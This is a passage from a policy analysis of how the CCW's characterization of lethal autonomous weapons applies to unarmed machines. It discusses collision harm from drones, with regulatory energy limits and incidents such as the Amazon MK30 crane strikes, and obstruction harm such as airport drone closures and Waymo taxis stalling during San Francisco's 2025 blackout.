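Read alone, "results in loss of life" looks like an effect test, which would be open to Norway's objection. In den Bosch addressed this on 4 September, in a formal session a few hours before the adoption. The words "is capable of", he said in the United Nations transcript, "govern the whole of what follows, including the manner of engagement". On this reading, a system that can kill is a LAWS even when it destroys an unmanned radar station. This is close to what New Zealand had described four days earlier.

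The chair then addressed the argument over purpose. He said that neither the purpose behind a system's design nor its "primary function" decides whether the characterization covers it, and that the group had considered proposals in those terms and not adopted them. When he asked whether any delegation wished to respond, nobody disputed this. But no supporter of "designed to" endorsed it either, and his statement explains the text but is not part of it. Even without his explanation, the text would be hard to read as a design test, because it uses the word "capable".

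Only Türkiye took the floor, and its delegate put several reservations on record, including one about paragraph 25. Türkiye regards the characterization in that paragraph as descriptive and open to future understandings, as subparagraph (c) provides. It would join the consensus provided that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not prejudge the nature of any later instrument. Türkiye takes "must" in the report to reflect only each state's existing duties, and it has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also said that the report should not restrict legitimate research and industry or require anyone to share source code or training data.

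These reservations concern how much should follow from the capability wording, not the wording itself. Türkiye thinks very little should follow, and its delegate said its consistent position was that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

### People who choose the target

Subparagraph (a) deals with systems for which a person has made some of the decisions in advance. If a programmer tells a weapon to look for tanks, the weapon can still be a LAWS, because the programmer has only described potential targets. But the description excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets".

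Several delegations worried about the word "group". The ICRC's delegate feared that a commander might name tanks in general as a group, leave the weapon to pick individual tanks, and claim the exclusion. Pakistan made the point more fully in the United Nations transcript, saying that armed forces normally determine groups of targets by their characteristics. If such a group counted as specific, the exclusion would defeat the rule, and a munition sent to search for targets over a wide area would no longer be covered. Pakistan asked the chair to put on record that such a group does not count as specific.

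On 4 September he explained that a "specific group" is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A system that makes its own choice within a class of targets is not excluded.

In den Bosch's statement dealt with groups of targets but not with the passage of time, a difficulty Brazil had raised. A loitering munition, which circles in the air until it finds its target, may search for hours or days. By the time it strikes, a bus may have parked beside the vehicle the commander chose. Brazil proposed to exclude a system only if the personnel also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement", and Switzerland, Ireland, Panama and others supported the idea.

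The exclusion could leave out some weapons made from civilian machines. A delivery drone flies to an address that a person has chosen. If someone replaces the parcel with a grenade and sends the drone to a particular house, the system contains a weapon, but a person has determined the specific target. It would therefore seem not to count as a LAWS, even though the drone finds its own way there and releases the grenade without further instructions. France's delegate said explicitly that where a human does the targeting, IHL applies and this text doesn't. The attack would be no more lawful as a result, but special rules on autonomous weapons would not cover what may be the simplest way to turn a delivery drone into a weapon.

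### A delivery drone and a stalled taxi

The table applies the conditions to two unarmed machines and, for comparison, to a quadcopter that an army has programmed to search for soldiers and drop grenades on them.

| Condition | Delivery drone over a city | Driverless taxi blocking a fire engine | Grenade-dropping quadcopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more weapons | No | No | Yes |
| Components operating together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
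| Can identify, select and engage a target | No, it finds an address | No | Yes |
| Can do so in a way that results in loss of life | No, though it can kill by falling | No, though the delay can kill | Yes |
| No intervention by a human operator | Yes | Yes, unless staff take over remotely | Yes |
| Within the scope of the CCW | No, in peacetime | No, in peacetime | Yes |

The last condition comes from the convention as much as from paragraph 25, because a protocol to the convention would have this limit in any case. The draft on the screen on 31 August began "Within the scope of the application of the CCW". According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch spoke of a characterization "within the framework of the CCW" when he presented the adopted report to the preparatory committee.

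Using the machines in a war removes only that obstacle. An army's unarmed drone might lose power on its way to a field hospital, fall, and kill a woman in her garden. The drone would have caused a death while operating without a pilot in an armed conflict, but it contained no weapon and neither selected nor engaged the woman. A driverless supply lorry that breaks down across the only road to the hospital may also cause a patient's death without having any target.

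If the parties deleted "one or more weapons", the description would still exclude both machines because of the word "target". If they replaced "engaging a target" with "harming a person", it would cover the falling drone, but it would cover the lorry, which hurts people by standing still, only under a much looser idea of harm. Each change would also bring in a larger number of ordinary machines. The result would no longer describe a kind of weapon, and it would be difficult to see why a convention on weapons should contain it.

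Machines that recognise people are a harder case. A driverless car detects pedestrians in order to avoid them, so it has some ability to identify a person and choose a path in relation to them. With different instructions, it could presumably steer towards them. The words "is capable of" leave it unclear whether a capability is only what a machine can do as it stands or also what it could do after a small change to its software. On the broader reading, almost any mobile robot with a camera would count, and only the word "weapons" would exclude it from the definition.

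It is therefore awkward that the opening doesn't define "weapon". States will probably use their existing definitions, many of which, such as Belgium's and Australia's, depend on design or use. The chair excluded purpose from the question of what the whole system can do, but purpose can still affect whether any part of it counts as a weapon. This will matter most for drones built to ram their targets, which may carry no explosive and have no separate part that anyone would call a weapon.

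So the choice of "capable of" over "designed to" matters for missiles and armed drones but makes almost no difference to the delivery drone or the taxi. Israel's wording would also have excluded both.

### Components that are not weapons

Unarmed machines can still come under paragraph 25 as parts of a combination that includes a weapon. For example, if a scouting drone passes coordinates straight to an automatic gun, the drone is a technological component of such a combination. How closely a component must be tied to the weapon therefore matters for non-weapons, and the delegations argued about this on 31 August when they debated the phrase "functionally integrated".

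Israel thought the phrase "functionally integrated" was too broad. Its delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that weapons rely on a great deal of outside information and that the sources of that information are not part of the weapon. Israel wanted the text to mention only a weapon's "integral" components. The United States also disliked the phrase because it wanted to make clear that the system as a whole, and not each component, identifies, selects and engages a target. Russia was willing to keep the phrase if the group moved it earlier in the sentence. It wanted the text to cover systems with parts in separate places, such as a launcher in one vehicle and the target-selection equipment in another.

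New Zealand said the important thing was that the parts "operate together". In a later United Nations transcript from the same week, a delegation offers those words as a simpler way to express functional integration, and the adopted text uses "operating together". In den Bosch said this wording had the same meaning and avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. His example on EJIL: Talk! is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not functionally integrated with it, but the two do operate together in a looser sense. In a network of many sensors and weapons, the sensor that finds the target may also differ from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which machines make up the LAWS. If Sari is right, the phrase Israel objected to kept the description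 narrower than the replacement does. His reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better than the chair's, although the chair's explanation gives governments a respectable reason to keep reading them narrowly.

India's delegate had argued that the components are not weapons in themselves and that most have more peaceful uses than military ones. A description that mentions them, the delegate said, should not hold back civilian research, a concern for many countries in the global south. India wanted a new paragraph based on guiding principle (j). The chair replied that the principles remained valid but that drafting elements of an instrument was a somewhat different exercise.

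India's premise is correct, since the same camera can help a drone land on a doorstep or find a soldier, but that doesn't mean paragraph 25 restricts camera makers. As Pakistan's delegate pointed out, the characterization by itself neither prohibits nor permits anything, and any legal consequences come from other paragraphs. By 3 September, In den Bosch had also removed the paragraph most likely to worry industry, because some delegations could not accept the word "shall". Austria regretted the deletion and said that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, according to the United Nations transcript. Component makers are more likely to be affected indirectly, for example if armies ask them for documents to use in a legal review.

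The objection is stronger against proposals to widen the description. India was uneasy about civilian components even though the text covers them only in combination with a weapon. The African Group did not want the measures to constrain technologies that states need for their security. A definition that covered unarmed delivery drones would give both much more to object to, and a single objection can block agreement in this forum.

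### The Review Conference

The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Supporters of a treaty had hoped for more. The UN General Assembly had called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the CCW. After the report's adoption, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the final text did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

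Governments disagreed about what should follow from the consensus. At the preparatory committee, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted the elements to become the basis of a negotiating mandate, and said another round of discussion would resolve nothing. Russia welcomed the report and asked for further discussion. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and said states should decide for themselves how to keep such weapons under human control.

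The Review Conference in November 2026 produced a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, but did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding. It could be a binding protocol or a political declaration.

Paragraph 25 may change in that time, because subparagraph (c) allows states to modify the characterization and to add or remove types of system. Israel and China can ask for "designed to" again, and Brazil can again raise the example of the munition that searches for days. Norway had advised the group in August to favor a broad definition, because it is easier to narrow a definition later than to broaden it.

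## Harm by collision

An unarmed drone falls outside the Geneva description whether the parties write "designed to" or "capable of", but it can still break an aircraft wing or a person's skull in a collision. The damage comes from the drone's kinetic energy rather than from chemical energy stored in a warhead.

This is kinetic energy, and it equals half the mass times the square of the speed:

E = ½mv²

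A drone's kinetic energy is in joules when its mass is in kilograms and its speed is in metres per second. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass and to the square of speed, so doubling a drone's speed quadruples its energy.

A collision usually releases little energy compared with an explosive. The explosive in a typical hand grenade, about 180 grams, releases about 800,000 joules, whereas a 5 kg drone flying at 20 metres a second carries 1,000. Heavier or faster objects can carry much more. A 40-tonne driverless lorry at 90 kilometres an hour carries 12.5 million joules, about as much as three kilograms of TNT, and at ten kilometres a second, a speed at which satellites can collide, one gram carries 50,000. The premise that non-weapons can cause harm comparable to that of weapons is therefore easy to accept for lorries. Whether it holds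 for small drones depends on what they hit and how fast that object is moving.

### Energy limits in drone rules

Civil aviation regulators already sort drones by the harm they could do to a person. The European Union's product regulation for drones (EUR-Lex, 2025, consolidated text) divides them into classes, mainly by maximum take-off mass including the payload. The American rules, in *Part 107* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), divide flights over people into four categories. The first three limit the drone's mass or the injury it could cause, and the fourth requires an airworthiness certificate. The last column below gives the formula's result for the heaviest drone in each class.

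| Class | Limit | Energy if an aircraft meets the drone at 100 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| EU C0 | Under 250 g, and at most 19 m/s | 1,250 J |
| EU C1 | Under 80 J passed to a person's head, or under 900 g; at most 19 m/s | 4,500 J at 900 g |
| EU C2 | Under 4 kg | 20,000 J |
| EU C3 | Under 25 kg | 125,000 J |
| US Category 1 | 0.55 lb (250 g) or less | 1,250 J |
| US Category 2 | Injury less severe than a rigid object causes with 11 foot-pounds (15 J) | Depends on mass |
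| US Category 3 | Injury less severe than a rigid object causes with 25 foot-pounds (34 J) | Depends on mass |

The European limit of 80 joules and the American limit of 34 joules measure different things. The European limit applies to the energy that reaches a person's head when a drone falls at its terminal velocity, the fastest speed it can reach in a fall. The American limits apply to the injury. A plastic drone that bends and breaks passes on only part of its energy, so it can carry more than 34 joules and still qualify for Category 3. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained in the Federal Register (2021) that "safety level" meant a limit on how severely kinetic energy, exposed rotors or safety defects could injure someone. It compared its concern about cut skin with an earlier rule on car windows. The limit of 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) was still in force in June 2026, according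 to eCFR's *§ 107.130 Category 3 operations*.

These are capability tests, although the American wording resembles a design test. It requires a drone to be "designed, produced, or modified" so that it will not cause a worse injury, but the drone passes or fails on the injury it would do, whatever its maker's purpose. The EU regulation does use design tests at the top of its scale, where, for example, a drone designed to carry people needs full certification. Under the same regulation, if a drone meets every requirement and still presents a risk, a member state must have the manufacturer or seller fix, withdraw or recall it.

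DroneXL (2026) reported in June that the EU's aviation safety agency had circulated a draft that would lower the lowest European weight threshold for drone registration and training from 250 grams to 100.

None of these limits works for aircraft. A 250-gram drone flying at 19 metres a second, the maximum for class C0, hits a person standing still with ½ × 0.25 × 19², or about 45 joules. If it hits an aircraft instead, the energy depends on the closing speed between the two. At a closing speed of 100 metres a second (360 kilometres an hour), the energy is ½ × 0.25 × 100², or 1,250 joules, almost 28 times as much. Most of that comes from the aircraft's motion, and all of it would if the drone were hovering. To keep such a collision under 80 joules, a drone would have to weigh less than 16 grams.

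Regulators protect aircraft mainly by keeping drones away from them. The EU classes have a height limit, normally 120 metres above the ground or the take-off point. Under Part 107, a drone must give way to all other aircraft, and its pilot or an observer must be able to see it throughout the flight.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

That last requirement is a serious obstacle to autonomous delivery. As CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, most commercial operators need an individual waiver to fly a drone farther than its pilot can see. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, that would make such flights routine.

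The most disputed part of the proposal would, in some circumstances, require a piloted aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically to yield to a drone. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists the exceptions, which include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and those flying over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, an association of private pilots, wants to keep the present right-of-way rules and require drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. AOPA's position seems stronger, because a pilot can hardly yield to a drone that is too small to spot in time, and only the piloted aircraft has people aboard.

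In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on this point, and the White House has been reviewing the final text since 10 July. The agency missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Operators still depend on waivers and exemptions.

### Simulated collisions with aircraft

The best-known research on how drone collisions damage aircraft comes from ASSURE, a group of universities that the FAA selected in 2015 as its research centre for drones. *UAS Airborne Collision Severity Evaluation* (Gomez, Olivares and colleagues, 2019) lists the questions for the first study, including whether engineers could treat a drone strike like a bird strike, for which aircraft makers already have standards.

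The researchers built computer models of two aircraft, a Learjet business jet and an airliner resembling the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. According to UAS Vision's *ASSURE Publishes UAS Airborne Collision Severity Evaluation Report*, airliners of this type make up 70 per cent of the commercial fleet. The researchers then simulated collisions with quadcopters of 2.7 and 4 pounds (1.2 and 1.8 kg) and fixed-wing drones of 4 and 8 pounds. The drones struck the windshield, the front edge of the wing, and the vertical and horizontal stabilizers, which are the small surfaces at the tail. Transportation Today reports that windshields were damaged least and horizontal stabilizers most. Some collisions caused no damage, while in the worst the drone went through the skin and into the aircraft.

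Researchers found that a drone did more damage than a bird of the same weight at the same speed, according to Mississippi State University's *ASSURE Researchers have a Good Week* (2017). They attributed this to solid parts such as motors and batteries, and concluded that bird-strike standards were not suitable for drones. Because the bird and the drone have the same kinetic energy, a capability test that measured only kinetic energy would treat them alike and underestimate the damage the drone could do.

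A follow-on study by ASSURE simulated the air flowing round a large aircraft and found that it did not push a small drone far enough aside to prevent a collision at any of the three points of impact examined. The same project modelled collisions with large helicopters. ASSURE (2021) describes a study that built a representative model of an airliner's engine fan, checked the drone model against physical experiments, and then simulated various cases in which an engine sucks in a drone.

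TV Technology's *ASSURE Finds Drone Collision Risk Minimal* took a less alarming view of the first study, emphasising that a quadcopter would not penetrate a windshield or make an engine throw broken parts through its casing. The story has a dateline of Shenzhen, home of DJI, which makes the Phantom 3 quadcopter used in the study. Still, the findings it emphasised are compatible with the others, since the windshield was damaged least. Both readings are possible partly because the researchers assessed damage to the structure but, as AviTrader notes, specifically did not explore how that damage would affect the flight. The study therefore cannot settle whether a hole in a stabilizer would bring an airliner down or only need repair. It also did not estimate how often collisions happen.

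### A crane in Arizona and a wing over Los Angeles

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, a suburb of Phoenix. These drones fly their routes without a pilot steering them. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) reproduces a factual narrative by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

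The crane reached the site at 5.30 in the morning. At about 6.58 Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops, as usual, and found no obstructions. The crane went up between 7.30 and 8.00, and the crews' next scan was due around midday. At 9.49 a drone struck the boom, which the crane's operator had extended to about 197 feet. The drone's planned route was about 200 feet above the ground. The operator stopped work and was assessing the strike when another drone hit. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) puts the second impact at about 9.58.

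Nobody was hurt. The first drone's battery came out and caught fire, while the crane had paint marks but no structural damage. A collision with a person could have been much worse. Each drone weighed more than 80 pounds (36 kg), according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*. The first covered about two kilometres in 99 seconds, so it averaged at least 20 metres a second and had over 7,000 joules of kinetic energy. That is about 90 times the European limit for a blow to the head, although a person would not have absorbed all of it.

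The American limits on flight over people did not apply to Amazon's flights. Those limits are in Part 107, which covers only drones under 55 pounds and excludes air carriers. Amazon was flying as a cargo carrier under a different part of the rules, with an FAA exemption.

No one involved appears to have meant harm or been plainly careless. The ground crews appear to have kept to their schedule, and the crane was where its operator was entitled to put it. The weakness was in the procedure, which allowed a crane to go up between two scans. The second collision looks less excusable because, if that drone flew the same route at the same speed, it took off about seven minutes after the first had crashed. Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, reported for Reuters that Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona the next day and said they would resume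 the day after, following an internal review. More frequent scans, or a rule that grounds the fleet when a drone goes missing, would address what went wrong, but calling the MK30 a weapon would not.

In the other collision, a person was flying the drone. On 9 January 2025 a firefighting aircraft on loan from Quebec was working on the Palisades fire in Los Angeles when a small consumer drone hit its left wing and made a hole roughly three inches by six. The aircraft landed safely but was out of service for several days during the emergency. In a plea agreement with federal prosecutors, the drone's pilot admitted that he had launched it from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire, and had lost sight of it after flying it more than two kilometres. Press reports identified it as a DJI Mini, a series in which most models weigh just under 250 grams. If they are right, the collision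 was close to the worked example above, because the drone was light enough for the lowest class in both Europe and the United States, and the American rules set no limit on impact energy for that class.

The drone's pilot pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. Prosecutors did not have to show that the drone was a weapon or that he wanted to hit anything. In Arizona there was no pilot at the controls to charge in the same way, so responsibility moves to the company and its procedures.

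### Drones built to ram

Some drones are designed to collide with their targets. The American arms company Anduril, for example, makes a quadcopter called the Anvil that knocks small drones out of the sky by flying into them. Such an interceptor can work without explosives because the impact itself causes the damage. At a closing speed of 40 metres a second, a 5 kg interceptor has 4,000 joules of kinetic energy relative to its target, and few small drones would survive the collision.

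Suppose a factory sells the same airframe to an army and a surveying company. The army's version has software that steers it into other drones, and the surveying company's has software that photographs roofs. If a surveying drone's navigation fails and it hits a police helicopter, it does the same damage as the army's drone would in the same collision.

Under a design test, the interceptor is a weapon and the surveying drone is not. The Belgian definition refers to putting "persons and/or materiel" out of combat, which fits the interceptor well because an enemy drone is materiel. But the only evidence of the difference between the two drones is in their software. If the army bought surveying drones and installed the ramming program itself, a strict reader of the definition would have to decide whether new software changes what an aircraft is designed to do. Adding the word "adapted", which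 the booby-trap definition includes, would avoid that question.

A use test gives the answer most people would probably want. The interceptor is a weapon when the army sends it against a target, and so is a surveying drone that somebody deliberately flies into a helicopter, but the lost surveying drone is not. The test is less useful in advance, because an official has to infer from the buyer's plans how an interceptor still in its crate will be used.

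The effect test wrongly classifies the surveying drone as a weapon because it damaged the helicopter, and wrongly excludes an interceptor that misses its target because it has harmed nothing.

A capability test is the most awkward of the four. If it measures only mass and speed, both machines are weapons, along with every other drone of that size. It could instead check whether the machine can find a moving aircraft and steer into it, which the roof-photographing software presumably cannot do. That distinction fails once the surveying company adds a collision-avoidance system. ASSURE's researchers recommended such "detect and avoid" systems to drone makers, and they require a drone to detect another aircraft and predict its path, the same abilities an interceptor needs to hit one. A capability test strict enough to catch interceptors could therefore penalise the safest civilian drones.

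Existing law covers the interceptor better than these difficulties suggest. It clearly fits Buchan's description of a weapon as an instrument that does physical harm in its normal or expected use, and a state that had joined Additional Protocol I would have to review it under Article 36 if its army bought it. Laws against armed drones may not cover it if they require something to be attached to the aircraft. It is also less certain that the Geneva wording does. Paragraph 25 requires at least one weapon among the parts, so the airframe would have to count as the weapon and the camera and processor as the other components, which is a natural enough reading. The system must also be able to engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. An interceptor that can steer only into small drones may never do that, but one that can steer into a light aircraft could kill its pilot. Even then,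 the exclusion for specific targets applies if a soldier picks out the particular drone to attack.

So a machine that does its damage by impact can still be a weapon. The surveying drone falls outside the definition because nobody intended it to hit anything, and for the same reason a weapons ban would be a strange way to deal with it.

### Collisions under aviation law

Defenders of the present arrangement can point to aviation safety law, which largely covers this kind of accident for civil aircraft. Part 107 forbids anyone to fly a drone so close to another aircraft that it creates a collision hazard, or so carelessly that it endangers someone's life or property. The pilot must check before takeoff that the drone is safe to fly, and must ensure that it would pose no undue hazard if it went out of control "for any reason". The pilot must also report any serious injury, or damage above $500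 to other people's property, to the FAA within ten days. None of these duties depends on whether the drone is a weapon or what it was built for.

Government agencies also enforce the drone rules, whereas the CCW has no inspectors. The FAA can inspect drones and records, fine operators and take away their certificates, while the NTSB investigates accidents but does not punish anyone. In the EU, national authorities supervise flights and can remove unsafe models from the market. According to the newsletter cyviation, a new EU regulation also extends the events that operators must report to include drone operations, including flights that stray outside their permitted airspace.

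This is strong evidence against the premise that no other rule deals adequately with the harm, at least for civil drones. The collisions in Arizona and Los Angeles happened despite the rules, but road accidents also happen despite traffic law, and they are not treated as a reason to put cars under arms control. A stronger objection is that the rules were written for human pilots. A duty not to be careless is easy to apply to a man who loses sight of his drone over a fire, but for a company whose drones fly themselves, regulators have to write equivalent duties into exemptions or new rules such as Part 108, which is late.

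The law has a clearer gap when the operator is a government. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basis of most civil aviation law, does not apply to state aircraft, including those in military, customs and police service. Governments promise only to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their state aircraft. In a war, the convention does not restrict the states involved. National rules often make the same exception. Part 107 covers only "civil" drones, and the EU's main aviation regulation excludes military and police flights unless a member state opts in.

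If an army bought an MK30 to carry spare parts and it flew into the same crane, the energy and the danger to the people below would be the same, but most of the civil rules would not apply. Armed forces do have their own airworthiness systems, and in the United States the general right-of-way rules bind military pilots in shared airspace. But the organisation flying the drone would also write many of the rules and check its own compliance, usually without an independent investigator who publishes the results.

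An army's interceptor counts as a weapon and should get a legal review. Its supply drone may have the same airframe, but most civil rules exempt it because the army flies it, and the weapons rules don't cover it because it is not a weapon. Governments could close this gap by holding their unarmed drones to civil safety standards whenever the drones fly over towns in peacetime, and by letting civil investigators examine crashes. That would be more direct than redefining weapons to include supply drones.

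## Harm by obstruction

Obstruction is harm that a machine does by being present, stopped or unpredictable where others have to pass. A drone obstructs aircraft just by being near a runway, and a driverless taxi blocks traffic when it stops across a junction. A machine that might move at any moment can cause as much trouble. In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters broke the window of one of Cruise's driverless cars to stop it from driving over their hoses.

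Limits on impact energy don't prevent a stationary taxi from causing harm by obstruction, because it has no kinetic energy. Limits on injury don't cover this harm either, because the taxi doesn't touch anyone. The person harmed may be a mile away, waiting for an ambulance that the taxi is blocking. The rules on attacks don't apply, since standing still isn't an act of violence.

The four tests for defining a weapon also handle this case poorly. The design and use tests exclude the taxi that delayed the ambulance because nobody meant it to block anything. An effect test could count the delay, but someone would have to show how the patient would have fared if the ambulance had arrived on time. A capability test would cover anything large enough to block a road, including a skip.

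### Closed runways

On the evening of 19 December 2018, staff at London's Gatwick Airport reported drones near the runway. The airport stayed closed for most of the next 33 hours. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting about 140,000 passengers, and easyJet alone put its costs at about £15 million.

It is still uncertain whether there was a drone. Sussex Police counted 129 sightings, 109 of them from witnesses it considered credible, but it never found a drone or a pilot and closed the investigation in 2019. Within days of the sightings, a senior detective said there might not have been any drone activity. The chief constable said some witnesses may have seen drones that the police had sent up to search.

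Reports of a drone were enough to close the runway. If there was no drone, no definition of a dangerous object could have covered what happened.

The same uncertainty affects many of the closures in Europe in autumn 2025.

| Airport | Disruption | What officials established |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 22 September 2025 | Nearly four hours; about 20,000 passengers | Police reported several large drones but caught none |
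| Munich, 2 and 3 October 2025 | Nearly 3,000 passengers on the first night and about 6,500 on the second | Two police patrols saw drones at the same time on the second night, but nobody identified them |
| Vilnius, 4 and 5 October 2025 | About 30 flights and 6,000 passengers | Balloons carrying smuggled cigarettes, some of which officials recovered |

A "confirmed" sighting usually means only that officials trusted the witness. The Munich sightings are stronger evidence than a single call from a passenger but weaker than a recovered aircraft. Vilnius is the only one of these three cases in which the objects were recovered, and they were balloons.

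Airport closures continued in 2026. Luxembourg's only airport stopped flights for several hours on 18 September after sightings of what its statement called "unauthorized unmanned aircraft" (Meduza, *Luxembourg’s only airport halted flights for hours after ‘unauthorized drones’ were detected*, 2026). It closed again three days later (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Airport Closes Again Following Drone Sightings*, 2026). Jersey Airport had a second consecutive evening of disruption on 31 October, which Noëth attributes to reports of drone activity (*Jersey Airport suffers second night of disruption after drone sightings*, 2026). At Cologne Bonn, a reported sighting stopped flights for about two and a half hours and diverted 15 passenger flights and some cargo flights (Airways Magazine, *Drone Sighting Halts Flights at Cologne Bonn Airport*).

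None of this is evidence about autonomy. Where nobody has found the drone, nobody can say whether a person was steering it.

### Taxis in front of fire engines

The evidence on driverless taxis is much firmer, because the vehicles stay where they are and the companies keep logs. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that San Francisco's transport and fire officials had documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and impeding traffic before California let Cruise and Waymo expand their commercial services in August 2023. By early that month, the fire department had counted about 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work.

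On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was running a large fleet of driverless taxis there. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car.

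Some later accounts give the number of stalled cars as about 1,500, including a report of a city hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, and a press release from Senator Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. This figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars. Waymo also points out that some stops were ordinary, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle.

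*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, one of which was 41 minutes late. Three incidents involved the fire department.

- At about 2.20 p.m. firefighters reached the burning substation and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for other crews.
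- A stalled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that dispatchers had sent out at 5.14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5.28 and were still asking when help would come at 5.55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5.32 p.m. the department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue. The first arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. At 5.53 a dispatcher was still on hold with the company.

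City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening. They spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes.

Waymo and the city disagree about the scale of the problem. Waymo's representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city's records show at least four. The city admits that its staff were too busy to keep good records and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo has better data, but at the March 2026 hearing it declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, so nobody outside the company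 can settle the disagreement.

The problem extended beyond the power cut. In July 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, including by driving into active emergency scenes. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) interpreted the warning as aimed at Waymo, which by then ran driverless cars in 11 American cities.

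### How a whole fleet stops at once

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo counted 7,000 dark signals that its cars drove through that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). In some cases, though, the software sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that the way is clear, and the car waits for the answer. From about 5 p.m., requests came in much faster than usual, answers took longer, and some cars stood still at junctions. Suspending the service at about 5.55 p.m. did not clear the streets, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

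A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. These numbers are invented, since Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has for each car. At 35 requests a minute, hardly any car waits for long. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait seven and a half minutes. An increase in demand of less than half has turned short pauses into waits long enough to block a street.

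Human drivers get stuck too, but usually for unrelated reasons. If 800 cars each have an independent one per cent chance of stalling on a given evening, about eight will stall on a typical evening, and almost never more than 20. If the cars instead share the same software, and on one evening in a hundred a situation the software cannot handle stalls all 800, the average is still eight an evening. A city with enough tow trucks for 20 cars can cope with the first fleet almost every night, but it cannot cope with the second on the night every car stalls. The average stoppage rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk that many cars will stall at once.

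Autonomous cars can stop at the same time because they share a phone network, as they can when they share software. In August 2023, as many as ten Cruise cars stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach, and the company said a music festival across the city had overloaded the wireless connection.

Preventing collisions also conflicts with preventing obstructions. A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain will hit fewer people and block more roads. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports Waymo data showing far fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers cause, as well as a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses. Both findings could be true and could result from the same cautious software. A regulator who looked only at crashes would encourage cars to stop more often.

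Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars there send fewer such requests. These changes address the cause of the December backlog, but they may not help with an earthquake or another event that disrupts the software in a new way.

### Rules on place, time and response

Several rules already deal with obstruction, and none of them depends on whether the machine is a weapon.

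| Rule | Place | Time | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace permission | Controlled airspace around airports | Before the flight | Get authorization from air traffic control |
| UK airport restriction zone | Within about 5 km of a protected airport, and along the runway approaches | While the zone is active | Get permission or stay out |
| US remote identification | Most of the country's airspace | From take-off to landing | Broadcast the drone's identity and position |
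| California emergency directive | The area that an official marks | Within two minutes | Direct the fleet to leave |
| California emergency line | Anywhere the cars operate | Within 30 seconds | Answer the call |

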